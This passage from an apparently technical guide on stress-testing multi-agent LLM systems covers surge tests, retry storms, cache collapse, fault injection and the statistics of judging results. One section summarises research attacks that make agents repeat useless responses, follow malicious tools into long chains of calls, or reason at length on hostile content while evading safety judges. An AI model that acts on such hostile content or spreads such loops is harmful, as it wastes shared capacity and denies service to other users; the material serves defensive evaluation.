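where $w_L$ is the largest factor by which the sustaining effect can multiply the load and $w_C$ the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. If agents in the running example make up to four attempts per call, $w_L$ is 4. Even if capacity never falls, the collective is safe only below 60/4 = 15 calls per minute. Its ordinary load is 40, so it is always vulnerable.

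### When the wait exceeds the timeout

In the ten-minute surge described earlier, the server receives 80 calls per minute and completes 60, so 200 calls are waiting at the end. Once the load returns to normal, the server takes another ten minutes to clear them.

This calculation assumes that agents wait as long as necessary. A call that joins a queue of 200 waits 200/60 = 3.3 minutes. If agents give up on an attempt after two minutes and make up to four attempts per call, every attempt times out while the wait exceeds two minutes. The 40 new calls per minute can then become 160 attempts per minute. The server still completes 60 attempts per minute, but all of them are for agents that have stopped waiting, and the backlog grows by 100 per minute. Retries would actually start eight minutes into the surge, so the backlog would pass 200 before the load returned to normal.

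A five-minute surge would have left 100 calls in the queue and a wait of 1.7 minutes. No call would have timed out, and the queue would have cleared in five minutes. Both surges exceed the server's capacity, but only the longer one pushes the wait past the timeout.

The figure of 160 also assumes that 40 new calls per minute keep arriving whatever happens to the earlier ones. This is realistic for a server with many independent customers. But an agent in the bug-fixing collective doesn't send its next call while it is stuck on one, so 160 is a worst case.

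### Running a surge test

For the bug-fixing collective, the procedure could look like this:

1. Measure capacity with retries off. The collective can handle 1.5 reports per minute.
2. Turn retries back on, with the timeouts used in production, and hold the load at one report per minute until delays and cache use settle.
3. Raise the load to two reports per minute for ten minutes.
4. Return to one report per minute.
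5. Watch for long enough that a healthy collective would have recovered.
6. Apply a recovery rule chosen before the test.
7. Repeat the run with the same reports at the same times, but without the surge.

Zhang and Wang counted a run as recovered once, in two consecutive one-minute windows, clients received at least 98% of the answers to new calls within 120 seconds and the queue was nearly empty and not growing. About 100 calls arrived in each window, but the bug-fixing collective gets only one report per minute, so it needs much longer windows. A reasonable rule might require two consecutive half-hour windows with at least 90% of the goodput of the run without a surge.

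A healthy collective needs at least 22 minutes to clear the backlog and finish the last repairs from the surge. The two windows take an hour, and the last reports in them have 20 minutes until their deadline, so the evaluator should watch for at least 100 minutes. With 30 reports per window, chance alone can change goodput by several reports, so one pair of runs isn't enough.

Choosing the rule for judging recovery in advance stops the evaluator from adjusting it to fit the results, although the rule may be a poor one. In *Inside the Trap*, Valse and Jannesari (2026) hit a model server with a burst of sessions in 30 runs. In all 30, the server then had no cache hits for the rest of the run, but only 23 runs met their definition of a trapped server, which required the backlog to grow at a certain rate. Most of the other seven used a random arrival schedule that happened to bring fewer sessions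 than planned. Valse and Jannesari kept the original verdicts and said they had found this explanation afterwards.

The test needs a run without a surge because a vulnerable system can also fail without one. Huang and Liu ran 12 pairs of tests in which both runs had the same ordinary sessions and only one had an added surge. Only the surge run failed in nine pairs, both runs failed in two, and neither failed in one. Without the comparison, the surge would have seemed to cause all 11 failures in the surge runs.

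### Retries and abandoned work

Zhang and Wang ran surge tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The surge of 107 seconds at 2.7 times capacity left about 182 seconds of work in the queue, but clients waited only 120 seconds per attempt. The researchers switched retries (up to three per call) and cancellation on and off. Cancellation stops the server's work on an attempt when the client gives up.

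The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Delivery is the share of calls made in the 12 minutes after the surge whose answers reached the client, including late answers from retries.

| Retries | Cancellation | Calls delivered | Recovery after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 72–75% | After 8–9 minutes |
| Off | On | 89–91% | After 6 minutes |
| On | Off | 0% | Not within 12 minutes |
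| On | On | 13–15% | Not within 12 minutes |

The other two models also recovered in every run without retries but never recovered with them. With retries on and cancellation off, clients received no results from the later calls on any of the three models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the server was still completing attempts at 95% to 98% of its capacity, so a graph of completed work would have looked almost perfect despite the failure.

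Cancellation saves the server from doing work that nobody is waiting for, and it helped when retries were off. With retries on, it raised delivery to 28–38% on the other two models, but no run recovered on any of the models.

Server logs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggest why. The queue held about 120 seconds' worth of attempts, so a retry typically reached the front less than half a second before its deadline. The server started processing the retry's 12,000-token prompt, the client timed out, and the next retry joined the back of the queue. Attempts that the server later cancelled accounted for 79% to 85% of the prompt tokens it processed. The server's standard token counter missed a third to half of all prompt processing because it counts a prompt only when the first token of the answer appears.

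Smaller surges had less effect, as expected from comparing the wait with the timeout. After a surge of 1.5 times capacity, which left 54 seconds of unfinished work, all three models recovered despite retries. A surge of twice the capacity left about 107 seconds of work, close to the timeout, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not recover, but the other two models did. Zhang and Wang ran each case only once, so the difference between the models may be due to chance.

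### Refusing retries or joining them to running work

Zhang and Wang then compared two ways to control retries at a proxy, a program that passes calls from clients to the server. A retry budget refuses retries once they exceed 10% of first attempts over the last minute. Joining, which the paper calls coalescing, connects a retry to the work already under way for the same call, so the server doesn't start again. With cancellation off, both methods restored service on all three models. The table gives the figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its "later calls" arrived at least two minutes after the surge.

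| Control | Later calls delivered within 120 s | Later calls delivered at all | Surge calls delivered at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | 78–82% | 82–85% | 51–54% |
| Joining | 83–90% | 100% | 100% |

Joining suits agents well because a task can stall if a single answer never arrives. If a repair made all 40 of its calls in this period, and each had an independent 15% chance of getting no answer, only about one repair in 700 would get all 40 answers. Joining delivers every answer, although nearly half of the answers to surge calls came late.

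Joining and cancellation can also interfere with each other. When the server cancelled work as soon as a client gave up, retries had no running work to join, and service didn't recover. Delaying cancellation by ten seconds fixed this because clients retried within three seconds. The retry budget worked better with immediate cancellation. That combination delivered over 99% of later calls on time, compared with 89% for joining with delayed cancellation, but still lost about half of the calls made during the surge. The budget might be the better choice for an application that has no use for late answers.

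Limiting the queue can also restore service, but the results depend on the configuration. With at most 100 attempts waiting or running on the server, service recovered as early as the recovery rule allowed, but only 41% of surge calls got an answer. With the same limit at the proxy and cancellation on, serving the newest attempts first delivered about 93% of surge calls, while serving them in order of arrival didn't restore service at all.

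### When a surge destroys cache reuse

A surge can also do lasting damage by making the server lose cached text that agents still need. Lu and colleagues showed this by replaying their Terminal-Bench sessions on SGLang, a program for serving models, with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. One H100 GPU processed prompts and another generated answers. Sessions arrived at 3.3 per minute, and in one run the rate doubled for ten minutes.

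| | Without surge | With surge |
|---|---|---|
| Goodput over the following hour | 138 sessions | 17 sessions |
| Share of prompt tokens read from the cache | 95% | 27% |
| Median time to the first answer token | 0.2 seconds | About 60 seconds |

In this study, goodput counts sessions that took at most four times as long as on an idle server and generated nearly all of their tokens on time, whether or not their results were correct. Goodput fell by about 88%, although the server completed 80% as many calls as in the run without a surge, because most of these calls belonged to sessions that were by then far too slow to count. After a smaller surge of 33%, the server recovered within twenty minutes.

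During the surge, the conversations of all open sessions, including those waiting for tools, together outgrew the cache. The system had to reprocess text the cache had discarded, which kept sessions open longer while new ones kept arriving. Once the open conversations totaled about twice the cache's size, the share of text read from the cache dropped to around 30%.

The usual load indicators gave little warning. Before the surge, the server was processing prompts at only a twelfth of its maximum rate, and its queue length and memory use suggested plenty of spare capacity. None of these figures includes conversations that the server will need again when a tool finishes. An evaluator should therefore also record the share of prompt text read from the cache and the total length of open conversations relative to the cache size.

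In the running example, suppose the server completes 60 calls per minute when it can reuse earlier text but only 25 when it can't. It can then handle the ordinary load of 40 calls per minute only with reuse. A surge that stops reuse can therefore leave the server overloaded after the load returns to normal, even if no agent ever retries.

To test whether leftover sessions were keeping the server in this state, Lu and colleagues injected a burst of short sessions at four times the base rate. After ten minutes, about 110 sessions were open, 65 of them from the burst. In one run, they ended all the burst sessions at that point, and service recovered within two minutes. In the other, they let the burst sessions finish, which took up to 25 more minutes. By then ordinary sessions had piled up too, and the server kept getting slower even after the last burst session had ended. An hour after the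 burst, the server had 2.4 times as many ordinary sessions open as it did in the run without a burst.

### How general the cache failure is

Two other studies from November 2026 found the same kind of failure on servers where one GPU both processes prompts and generates answers. In Huang and Liu's paired tests, an AMD GPU ran Qwen3-8B with the server program vLLM at about 70% of the load it could sustain. A five-minute burst raised arrivals to 2.5 times the normal rate. After the burst in a typical failed run, the server read only about 10% of prompt tokens from the cache and completed less than half as many calls as before. When the run ended 70 minutes after the burst, more than 100 sessions were open, compared with about ten in healthy runs.

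SGLang withstood a short burst that sometimes broke vLLM, but Huang and Liu found that a larger burst broke SGLang too. In four more pairs of SGLang runs, every run with a burst failed and every run without one stayed healthy. Their evidence for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, is weaker. When they used session lengths and timings from SWE-bench recordings, only one of four runs with a burst clearly stayed broken, and a longer run without a burst eventually failed too.

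Valse and Jannesari tested five configurations, with two server programs, two types of GPU and two models. In all 30 runs with a burst of 200 sessions within a minute and no limit on active sessions, there were no cache hits for the remaining two hours. All 30 runs without a burst stayed healthy, as did all 30 with both a burst and a limit. However, most of the runs that failed still had a few burst sessions open at the end, so those runs aren't evidence that the failure outlasted its trigger. Of all the stuck runs in their study, 16 had no trigger sessions left, and 15 of these had no further cache hits.

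Systems can also become trapped without a load spike. Valse and Jannesari made every tool call 30 seconds slower, and one of three runs became trapped when the slowdown lasted 15 minutes, while all three did when it lasted 30. One of five servers that Huang and Liu tested became trapped after they emptied its cache without adding load.

Lu and colleagues suggest using throughput in the trapped state to judge how far arrivals must fall before the server can recover. Valse and Jannesari found that this could be misleading on their servers. In 57 trapped runs, sessions finished at 1.10 to 2.03 times the rate that the server could sustain with its cache switched off, even though the server was reusing almost nothing from its cache. As the queue grew, long sessions waited longer between calls, so the server spent more time on the early calls of new sessions, whose prompts are short.

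Valse and Jannesari tested whether a trapped server would recover if arrivals were cut 20 minutes after the burst. When they cut arrivals to 1.15 times the no-cache capacity, all three runs stayed trapped, even though the trapped server's apparent throughput was higher, at 1.32 to 1.41 times that capacity. After a cut to 0.85 times, the backlog shrank, but so slowly that all three runs were still trapped 105 minutes later. Huang and Liu's figures also suggest that the no-cache capacity is the threshold. They estimated that a trapped server could clear its work only if arrivals stayed below about 0.013 sessions per second, while a healthy one could sustain 0.035.

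Both accounts may be right about their own systems, because the server that Lu and colleagues tested still reused some text after the collapse. Session length also matters. When nearly all sessions had exactly 20 calls, Valse and Jannesari's trapped servers finished sessions at below the no-cache rate. Measuring capacity with the cache switched off is safer than inferring it from a server that has already collapsed.

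### Testing a cause by removing it

To find out why a system fails to recover from a surge, the evaluator can repeat the test with one suspected cause removed and everything else unchanged. If the system now recovers, that cause was necessary for the failure. In Zhang and Wang's runs without retries, the system recovered, so retries were necessary for the failure. When they used cancellation to remove most of the abandoned work, service still didn't recover, so abandoned work alone couldn't explain the failure.

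To test the cache's role, Huang and Liu turned off cache reuse and ran the server at about 80% of its resulting lower capacity. They then injected about as many extra sessions as in the paired tests. Without reuse, the burst caused only a temporary delay. The backlog rose and later shrank, and by the end two of the four runs had returned to the level of their matching runs without a burst. The other two were still catching up.

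When Lu and colleagues ended the burst sessions, they freed space in the cache and removed the calls those sessions had yet to make, so we can't tell from recovery alone which change mattered. Huang and Liu came closer to separating the two by pausing active sessions between calls and resuming them later. This reduces the number of sessions competing for the cache without removing any work.

| Action on a collapsed server | Runs that recovered |
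|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 |
| Limit new sessions only | 2 of 8 |
| Also pause active sessions, with a fixed limit | 7 of 7 |

Pausing sessions restored cache reuse within six minutes. Limiting new sessions worked twice, taking over 20 minutes each time. In a similar test, Valse and Jannesari restored all nine trapped servers without rejecting a session, and the servers stayed healthy after the limit ended. Paused sessions waited six to nine minutes on average, so some tasks could still miss their deadlines.

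Cache reuse can recover even when the whole system hasn't. Huang and Liu got reuse back above 90% with Qwen3-32B by pausing sessions, but the queue kept growing because sessions arrived slightly faster than even a healthy server could finish them. These runs would have counted as recovered under a rule based only on the cache.

### Mapping vulnerability

A single surge test covers one base load and one surge size. To measure a system's safety margin, the evaluator can vary both and record which combinations lead to a lasting failure. The table gives calculated results for ten-minute surges in the running example, with a two-minute timeout and four attempts per call. The calculation assumes that calls are independent and ignores random variation and cache losses.

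| Base load (calls per minute) | +50% | +100% | +200% | +300% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | Fails |
| 30 | Recovers | Recovers | Fails | Fails |
| 40 | Recovers | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 50 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Even at a base load of 20 calls per minute, a third of the server's capacity, a large enough surge causes a lasting failure. The map also depends on the timeout. If agents waited four minutes instead of two, the collective would recover from a doubling of its ordinary load, because the longest wait would be 3.3 minutes. Huang and colleagues likewise found that a longer timeout made a web application less vulnerable, though it also delayed the detection of failed requests.

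Lu and colleagues mapped cache failures with a simulator. On a system with one GPU for prompts and three for answers, a surge of 300% did lasting damage at half the load that would overload the server without a surge. Close to that overload point, a surge of 50% was enough. More cache helped but didn't remove the problem. With a second cache 40 times the size of the GPU's own, the system could recover from a doubling of load at base loads of up to 19.5 sessions per minute, up from 9.

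The boundary on such a map can be very sharp. When Huang and colleagues cut a database's processor time by 78% for ten seconds, it recovered. An 80% cut for ten seconds caused a lasting failure that reduced successful requests by about 90%, but the same cut for nine seconds did not. Chance also affects the outcome near the boundary. In Valse and Jannesari's tests, every run recovered from a burst of 40 sessions, one run in three failed to recover from a burst of 50, and no run recovered from a burst of 60. Each cell near the boundary therefore needs several runs, and the map should show the share that failed.

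Testing every cell on real hardware would take too long for most evaluators. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining queueing models, simulators and service emulators to predict where a service is vulnerable. Evaluators should then test the cells near the predicted boundary on real hardware, because simulators can be badly wrong. Lu and colleagues compared their simulator with hardware runs they had not used to calibrate it, on the coding tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The simulator predicted goodput to within 11% for four methods of managing the server, but overestimated it by a factor of 2.6 for another.

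A few of those real runs should use live agents. All four November 2026 experiments replayed recorded or synthetic calls, so they tested shared servers under agent-like load, not the agents' own decisions. Lu and colleagues also point out that their independent sessions left out the case where a parent agent keeps its conversation in the cache while it waits for a worker. In the bug-fixing collective, the planner's conversation would take up cache space during all 20 of the coder's calls, and it would stay there longer as the server slowed.

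## Testing with injected faults and hostile inputs

In fault injection, the evaluator deliberately breaks something, such as a tool or a message, while keeping the load normal, then measures how much useful work the collective loses. A surge test instead puts a heavy load on a system whose parts all work. Engineers first used fault injection on hardware, and Netflix later applied it to live internet services under the name chaos engineering. Much the same experiment works for hostile inputs, which an attacker writes to slow agents down or get them stuck.

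### Running a fault experiment

The evaluator first chooses a fault and a place to inject it. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults in the three main places: messages between agents, calls to the model and calls to tools. In the bug-fixing collective, the evaluator could block the tester's report to the planner, slow down the test tool, crash the coder's session or delete half the lines of a test result.

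Faults also differ in how long they last. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) distinguishes permanent, transient and intermittent faults, and bases its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 code repositories. Without data like this, an evaluator may test whichever faults are easiest to program.

Each task then runs at least twice, with the fault and without it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, sent their fault-free runs through the same injection software with the faults switched off, so the software couldn't cause a difference. They also checked that each fault had reached its target, and left out the 318 of 16,200 planned cases where it hadn't because the run ended too early.

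One of their measures is how often the faulted run failed in pairs where the clean run succeeded. This measure can attribute chance failures to the fault. If the collective has an 80% chance of repairing any given bug, even a harmless fault would seem to break 20% of the successful repairs. A second clean run of each task corrects for this. If 35% of the faulted runs fail and 20% of the second clean runs do, the fault accounts for about 15 percentage points.

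The measured effects of injected delays are noisy too. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) added about 15 seconds to messages between agents. The affected steps took anywhere from 3 seconds less to 26 seconds more than in clean runs, because the agents' own work varied so much.

The evaluator should also vary the fault rate, starting low. With 40 calls per repair and independent faults, a fault rate of 0.5% per call affects 18% of repairs, 2% affects 55%, and 5% affects 87%. At each rate, the evaluator records goodput and the number of stalled tasks. To measure recovery time, the evaluator ends the fault after, say, ten minutes and times how long goodput takes to match the clean run, as in a surge test.

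Injecting random faults into separate calls can't reproduce an outage that hits every agent at once. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 agents in parallel against a simulated model provider. After a brief outage, all the agents retried at the same fixed interval. Each wave of retries exceeded the provider's rate limit, and 25% of requests failed permanently.

The usual remedy is to make each wait longer than the last and add a random delay, so that the agents don't all retry at the same time. But the agents also have to keep retrying for long enough. In Pandey and Singh's script for reproducing the problem, the provider accepts 15 requests per minute, so 100 requests take at least six minutes however well the agents space them.

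### Loud and silent faults

Pandey and Singh call a failure loud if ordinary monitoring can detect it, for instance from an error code. In a silent failure, every request reports success but the content is wrong. Some silent failures appear only under load. Pandey and Singh found one in their own test software, which let simultaneous conversations overwrite each other's histories. A score for preserving context fell from nearly perfect with 5 conversations at a time to about 28% with 100.

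In the experiment on lost and damaged messages, 20.7% of the 8,335 failed runs with complete records gave no immediate sign of failure. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and 26.3% when its content was altered, but zero when the message with the final evidence never arrived or came too late. In one run, a message was missing three required pieces of evidence, but the agent responsible for checking it accepted it because its format was still valid.

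Reading the logs may not reveal which fault occurred. Zhang and colleagues injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications and asked language models to identify the fault from the record of a single run. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type in only 24.8% of cases. A bypassed safety check was especially hard to spot, even with a clean run for comparison. An evaluator who relies on error messages will therefore undercount failures.

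### Faults in a single agent's tools

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested single agents on 20 tasks, such as booking flights and handling support tickets, over 1,280 runs. Some runs had tool faults, including timeouts, rate limits and incomplete responses. The study's main result, a fall in success from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the tasks, not from these faults.

When 15–20% of tool calls failed, success fell by 7.5% for a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, and by 10% for an agent that also reflects on its failures. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflecting agent from 35 of 52.

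Agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits and 79 of 80 with timeouts. Rate limits seemed to do the most harm, partly because agents gave up instead of waiting, but with only 80 runs for each type of fault, the difference is too small to rank them.

Each fault also led the simple agent to make 1.2 extra tool calls on average, and the reflecting agent 1.8. In a collective, these extra calls would compete with other agents' work, which a test of one agent can't show.

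### Lost messages and crashed agents in a collective

Zhou and colleagues tested collectives in three arrangements on 100 tasks in five areas, including web administration and software repair, with three models. In the first arrangement, work passes along a chain from a planner to a worker, then to a verifier, and then to an agent that makes the final decision. In the second, a supervisor directs the worker and checks the evidence. The third, which they call "flat", is the chain plus a second route that takes the worker's evidence straight to the final agent.

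The table shows how often DeepSeek V4 Flash still completed web administration tasks after one kind of message was lost. It includes only tasks that succeeded without a fault.

| Lost message | Chain | Supervisor | Chain with second route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for work | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Tool result | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Evidence for the final decision | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

After losing a tool result, the agents could often look up the information again. Of 110 such runs with the chain or the supervisor, 82 obtained the data later, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs that never obtained it all failed. When the evidence disappeared at the end, no agent looked it up again. On the forum, software and office tasks, agents had no chance to recover information even when it was lost earlier, and every run that lost a request or a tool result failed.

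Across all tasks and faults, the arrangement with a second route succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the supervisor. This advantage is partly due to the experiment's design, because the second route copied the evidence before the injector could affect it, so the backup was always intact. A backup route is valuable as long as the same fault can't break both routes, but in a follow-up test where the fault reached every route, none of 18 runs succeeded.

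Changing the model helped much less. It rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while adding the second route rescued 19.3% to 27.0%.

Of the 15,882 runs with an injected fault, 80.2% failed. This rate doesn't predict how often real collectives fail, because the researchers put a fault into every one of these runs, usually in the evidence for the final decision. Some failed runs had the right answer but lacked the required evidence. The study also measures success on individual tasks, not goodput under load.

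Crashes are easier to notice than damaged messages. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) attached a checking program to each agent to review other agents' work. If an agent times out or keeps failing review, a separate agent supplies a replacement. The paper compares this design with existing systems on software development, tool use and science questions, with crashed agents, scrambled instructions, scrambled outputs and all three combined.

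When building programs with a graphical interface, MA-Mesh succeeded 66% to 69% of the time at crash rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. Over the same range, the success rate of RTADev, which checks new work against earlier steps, fell from 21% to 10%. The checking programs detected every crashed agent but only 82% of those with scrambled outputs.

Lee and colleagues assume that the checking programs and the agent that makes replacements never fail. They also report accuracy but not how many tasks would miss a deadline, which matters because a crashed agent's replacement can start only after a timeout.

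### Attacks that block or slow agents

An attacker can reduce a collective's output without asking for anything a model would normally refuse. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that spreads from each agent to the agents it talks to and makes them repeat a useless response. In teams of ten that shared all their messages, the attack blocked 30% to 92% of agents, depending on the model and software, and peaked after about two rounds.

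With more restricted connections, such as chains, rings and trees, the attack blocked 57% to 98% of agents. A star, in which one agent connects all the others, was the most vulnerable layout for three of the four models. Those models, which include GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. The researchers counted blocked agents rather than lost tasks, and these counts can differ a lot because blocking the planner alone may stop every task. Blocked agents keep producing messages, so to find them an evaluator would need to test for activity without progress.

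Other attacks let the task finish but make it use far more computation. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave single agents a malicious tool that led them through long chains of unnecessary calls. For Llama 3.3 70B on one benchmark, average output rose from 260 tokens per request to 81,830. The researchers also ran a fixed, harmless workload on the same hardware to measure the effect on other users. Across six models and two benchmarks, that workload's throughput fell by 35% to 66%, with an average drop of half.

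The attacked agents still finished 76% to 96% of their tasks correctly while making the unnecessary calls, compared with 84% to 100% normally. Models that judged each run's safety flagged fewer than 3% of the runs. Limits on tokens and tool calls reduced the extra usage but usually didn't stop the attack, because the agents used up most of what the limits allowed.

Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *OTora*, slowed single agents by exposing them to content that caused long, irrelevant reasoning. With Llama 3.1 70B, the time for a shopping task rose from 30 to 325 seconds, while accuracy went from 95% to 96.1%. Email and operating-system tasks slowed by similar factors. These delays apply only once the first stage of the attack has got the agent to open the attacker's content.

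A refusal test would probably miss all three attacks. The user's request is legitimate and the hostile content can look harmless, so there is little for the model to refuse. Refusing the user's task wouldn't help, because the user would still get no result. In the tool and reasoning attacks, even a check of the final answer would usually find nothing wrong. A test with a deadline does catch the problem, because a 12-minute repair that took ten times as long would finish correctly after two hours, too late to count toward goodput.

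Attackers can also overload a safety filter to delay every agent that depends on it, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues showed in *From Shield to Target* (2026).

### Comparing accidents with attacks

Attacks sometimes do much more damage than accidents at the same point in a system. Lee and colleagues tested both on the same tasks. The table shows success on the graphical-interface tasks when agents' outputs were randomly altered (by replacing, deleting or shuffling words) or contained malicious content. C+I is a system with extra agents that challenge and inspect the others' work.

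| System | No fault | Randomly altered outputs | Malicious outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTADev | 66% | 40–55% | 20% |
| C+I | 68% | 40–55% | 4% |
| MA-Mesh | 75% | 52–66% | 52% |

A test with only random errors would have rated RTADev and C+I about equally. But RTADev succeeded 49% of the time when the task description contained malicious content, compared with 30% to 37% when its instructions were randomly scrambled.

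For a fair comparison, the accident and the attack should affect the same number of messages at the same point in the work. The most vulnerable point depends on the system. In the web administration tasks, losing the final evidence did the most harm in the chain, but the least when there was a second route. An attacker can look for the most vulnerable point and target it, so the evaluator should test accidents there as well as at random points.

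Attackers also keep the best of many attempts, so comparing the most damaging of 100 hostile inputs with an average accident exaggerates the difference between attacks and accidents. A fairer test would choose the hostile input in advance, try it on new tasks, and compare the damage with both the average and the worst of 100 accidents.

The attacker's effort also matters, including on failed attempts. With access to a model's internals, OTora's first stage succeeded 89% to 95% of the time after an average of 50 to 75 rounds of optimisation. Without that access, it succeeded 39% to 58% of the time and took 430 to 620 rounds. (The paper also gives a limit of 500 rounds, so the higher figures are doubtful.) Li and colleagues estimate the success rate of the whole attack by multiplying the success rates of its two stages. For shopping agents, this gives up to 87% with Llama 3.1 70B and 48% with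 GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the attacker lacked access to the model's internals.

The evaluator should record the resources needed to prepare an attack separately from those needed to carry it out. A malicious tool may take a lot of work to develop, but it can then slow every agent that uses it with little extra work from the attacker. For accidents, the evaluator can estimate the expected loss by multiplying the damage from one fault by how often it happens in production. Past frequency is a poor guide to attacks because an attacker can choose when to strike. For these, it is more useful to estimate the largest loss an attacker could cause with a given budget and level of access.

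Finally, both tests should measure the effect on tasks that were not targeted. Suppose three of the 60 bug reports in an hour are hostile, and each causes 400 extra calls. Those 1,200 calls use all of the server's spare capacity for that hour. All three repairs may still be correct while the other 57 tasks wait in a growing queue. The evaluator should therefore report the goodput of those 57 tasks separately and compare it with their goodput in a run without the attack.

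## Judging and reporting the results

The evaluator has to decide from the measurements whether the collective is ready to use. The fairest way is to compare each measurement with a limit chosen before the test, so nobody can change the limit to suit the result.

### What existing guidance asks for

OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation for software security, worked with more than 100 experts to list the ten most critical security risks for agents. One entry covers cascading failures, in which a fault in one agent or component causes faults in others. According to SC Media, the symptoms listed in the entry include faults that spread rapidly, faults that cross from one customer's system to another's, and feedback loops that repeat unsafe actions.

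The entry does recommend a test of the whole system. Velida quotes its ten guidelines in *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*. One is for operators to re-run the last week's recorded agent actions in an isolated copy of the production system, and to expand the agents' policies only if the damage stays within "predefined blast-radius caps". None of the ten gives a number for these caps. Velida suggests limiting the rise in tool calls per turn to 20% and errors to 5%, but these are a developer's own example figures.

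A replay of last week's actions would also miss some failures. It won't include a surge if the week had none, and recorded actions can't show how agents would react to a delay. Velida's version avoids the second problem by sending the recorded user messages to a live agent.

Official guidance is at an earlier stage. The US standards agency NIST launched a programme in February 2026 to develop technical standards for agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury lists methods for assessing resilience among the programme's areas and thinks the programme may lead to later guidance. As both sources describe it, the programme sets no thresholds, so operators have to choose their own for now.

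### Setting limits

Suppose the company with the bug-fixing collective chooses six limits, including these four. At least 42 of the 60 bug reports that arrive each hour must count towards goodput, because the company's engineers can handle the other 18. The collective must be able to take up to 75 reports an hour before its backlog starts to grow, since the company expects a fifth more reports next year. At most 4% of tasks may stall, because an engineer has to find and restart each one. At most 1.5% of tasks may end in harm.

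The other two limits apply to a surge that doubles arrivals for ten minutes. The collective must recover within 40 minutes, and the true rate of failing to do so must be below 20%. In the following hour, the server may receive at most 1.25 times the normal 40 attempts per bug report, and it would saturate at 1.5 times the normal number.

The recovery rule suggested earlier, which required two half-hour windows in a row with at least 90% of normal goodput, is too strict for this purpose. If a healthy collective has an independent 77% chance of repairing each bug in time, it would fail that rule by chance in about a quarter of runs. A single hour with at least 75% of normal goodput works better, because the same collective would fall short less than once in a thousand runs. This rule can miss a lasting loss of 10% or 20%, so the evaluator should also compare average goodput across all the runs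 with a surge to the average across all the runs without one.

The collective has to meet all six limits. An average score would let fast repairs make up for deleted customer data.

### How many runs are needed

A handful of successful runs proves little about rare failures. In DPBench, the dining puzzle, GPT-5.2 never deadlocked in 20 runs when its agents took turns. Hasan and BusiReddyGari report a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 16.1% for that result, which means that a true deadlock rate of 16% would still be compatible with it. They used the Wilson interval, which for a share $\hat p$ of $n$ runs is

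$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives an interval of zero width when there are no failures, as if 20 runs had proved that failure was impossible. With no failures, the upper end of the Wilson interval is $z^2/(n+z^2)$. It falls to 11.4% after 30 runs, 5% after 73 and 1% after 381. (The limit of nearly 14% given earlier for 20 harmless runs is one-sided, so it is slightly lower.)

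For any measure that depends on the shared system, the sample size $n$ is the number of runs, not the number of tasks. Tasks in the same run share a queue, a cache and a set of locks, so they tend to fail together. Suppose an evaluator does 20 runs of 120 tasks each. Nothing stalls in the first 19 runs, but in the last one an agent never releases a lock and 60 tasks stall. The evaluator has seen one bad run in 20, so the true share of bad runs could be anywhere from 0.9% to 23.6%, and adding tasks to each run would hardly narrow this range. Treating all 2,400 tasks as independent would give a stall rate of 2.5% with an interval of 1.9% to 3.2%, which is too narrow because all 60 stalls came from the same lock.

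For averages such as goodput, the evaluator calculates one value per run and then the interval

$$\bar x \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean over runs, $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $t$ is about 2.1 for 20 runs. If goodput varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 tasks per hour, 18 runs are enough to estimate the mean to within 1.5.

Testing for harm takes many more trials because the limit on harm is so low. The evaluator can run most of these tests one task at a time, with each task in its own copy of the system. These tasks share no queue, so 400 different tasks count as 400 trials. Agents might do harm only under load, so the evaluator should still report any harm in the shared runs.

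A result passes if its whole interval is on the right side of the limit, fails if all of it is on the wrong side, and is otherwise undecided. One failed recovery in 20 runs would be undecided, because the interval reaches 23.6% and the limit is 20%. A second batch of 20 runs without failures would lower the upper end to 12.9%. The evaluator should plan this second batch in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good would bias the result. Hasan and BusiReddyGari likewise fixed their sample sizes before collecting data.

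### A configuration that passes and one that fails

The company tests two configurations with the same models, instructions and tools. In configuration 1, agents wait two minutes for an answer and make up to four attempts per call, with no other controls. Configuration 2 adds a proxy that joins retries to work already under way, and a budget of 100 calls per bug report, after which the task stops safely.

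Each configuration gets 20 live runs with a surge and 20 without. A run lasts 160 minutes, with 30 minutes for the load to settle, 10 for the surge and 120 to watch for recovery. The 40 runs take about 107 hours of server time per configuration. Separate overload runs measure when the backlog starts to grow. The results in the table are invented, and their 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Measure | Limit | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 |
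|---|---|---|---|
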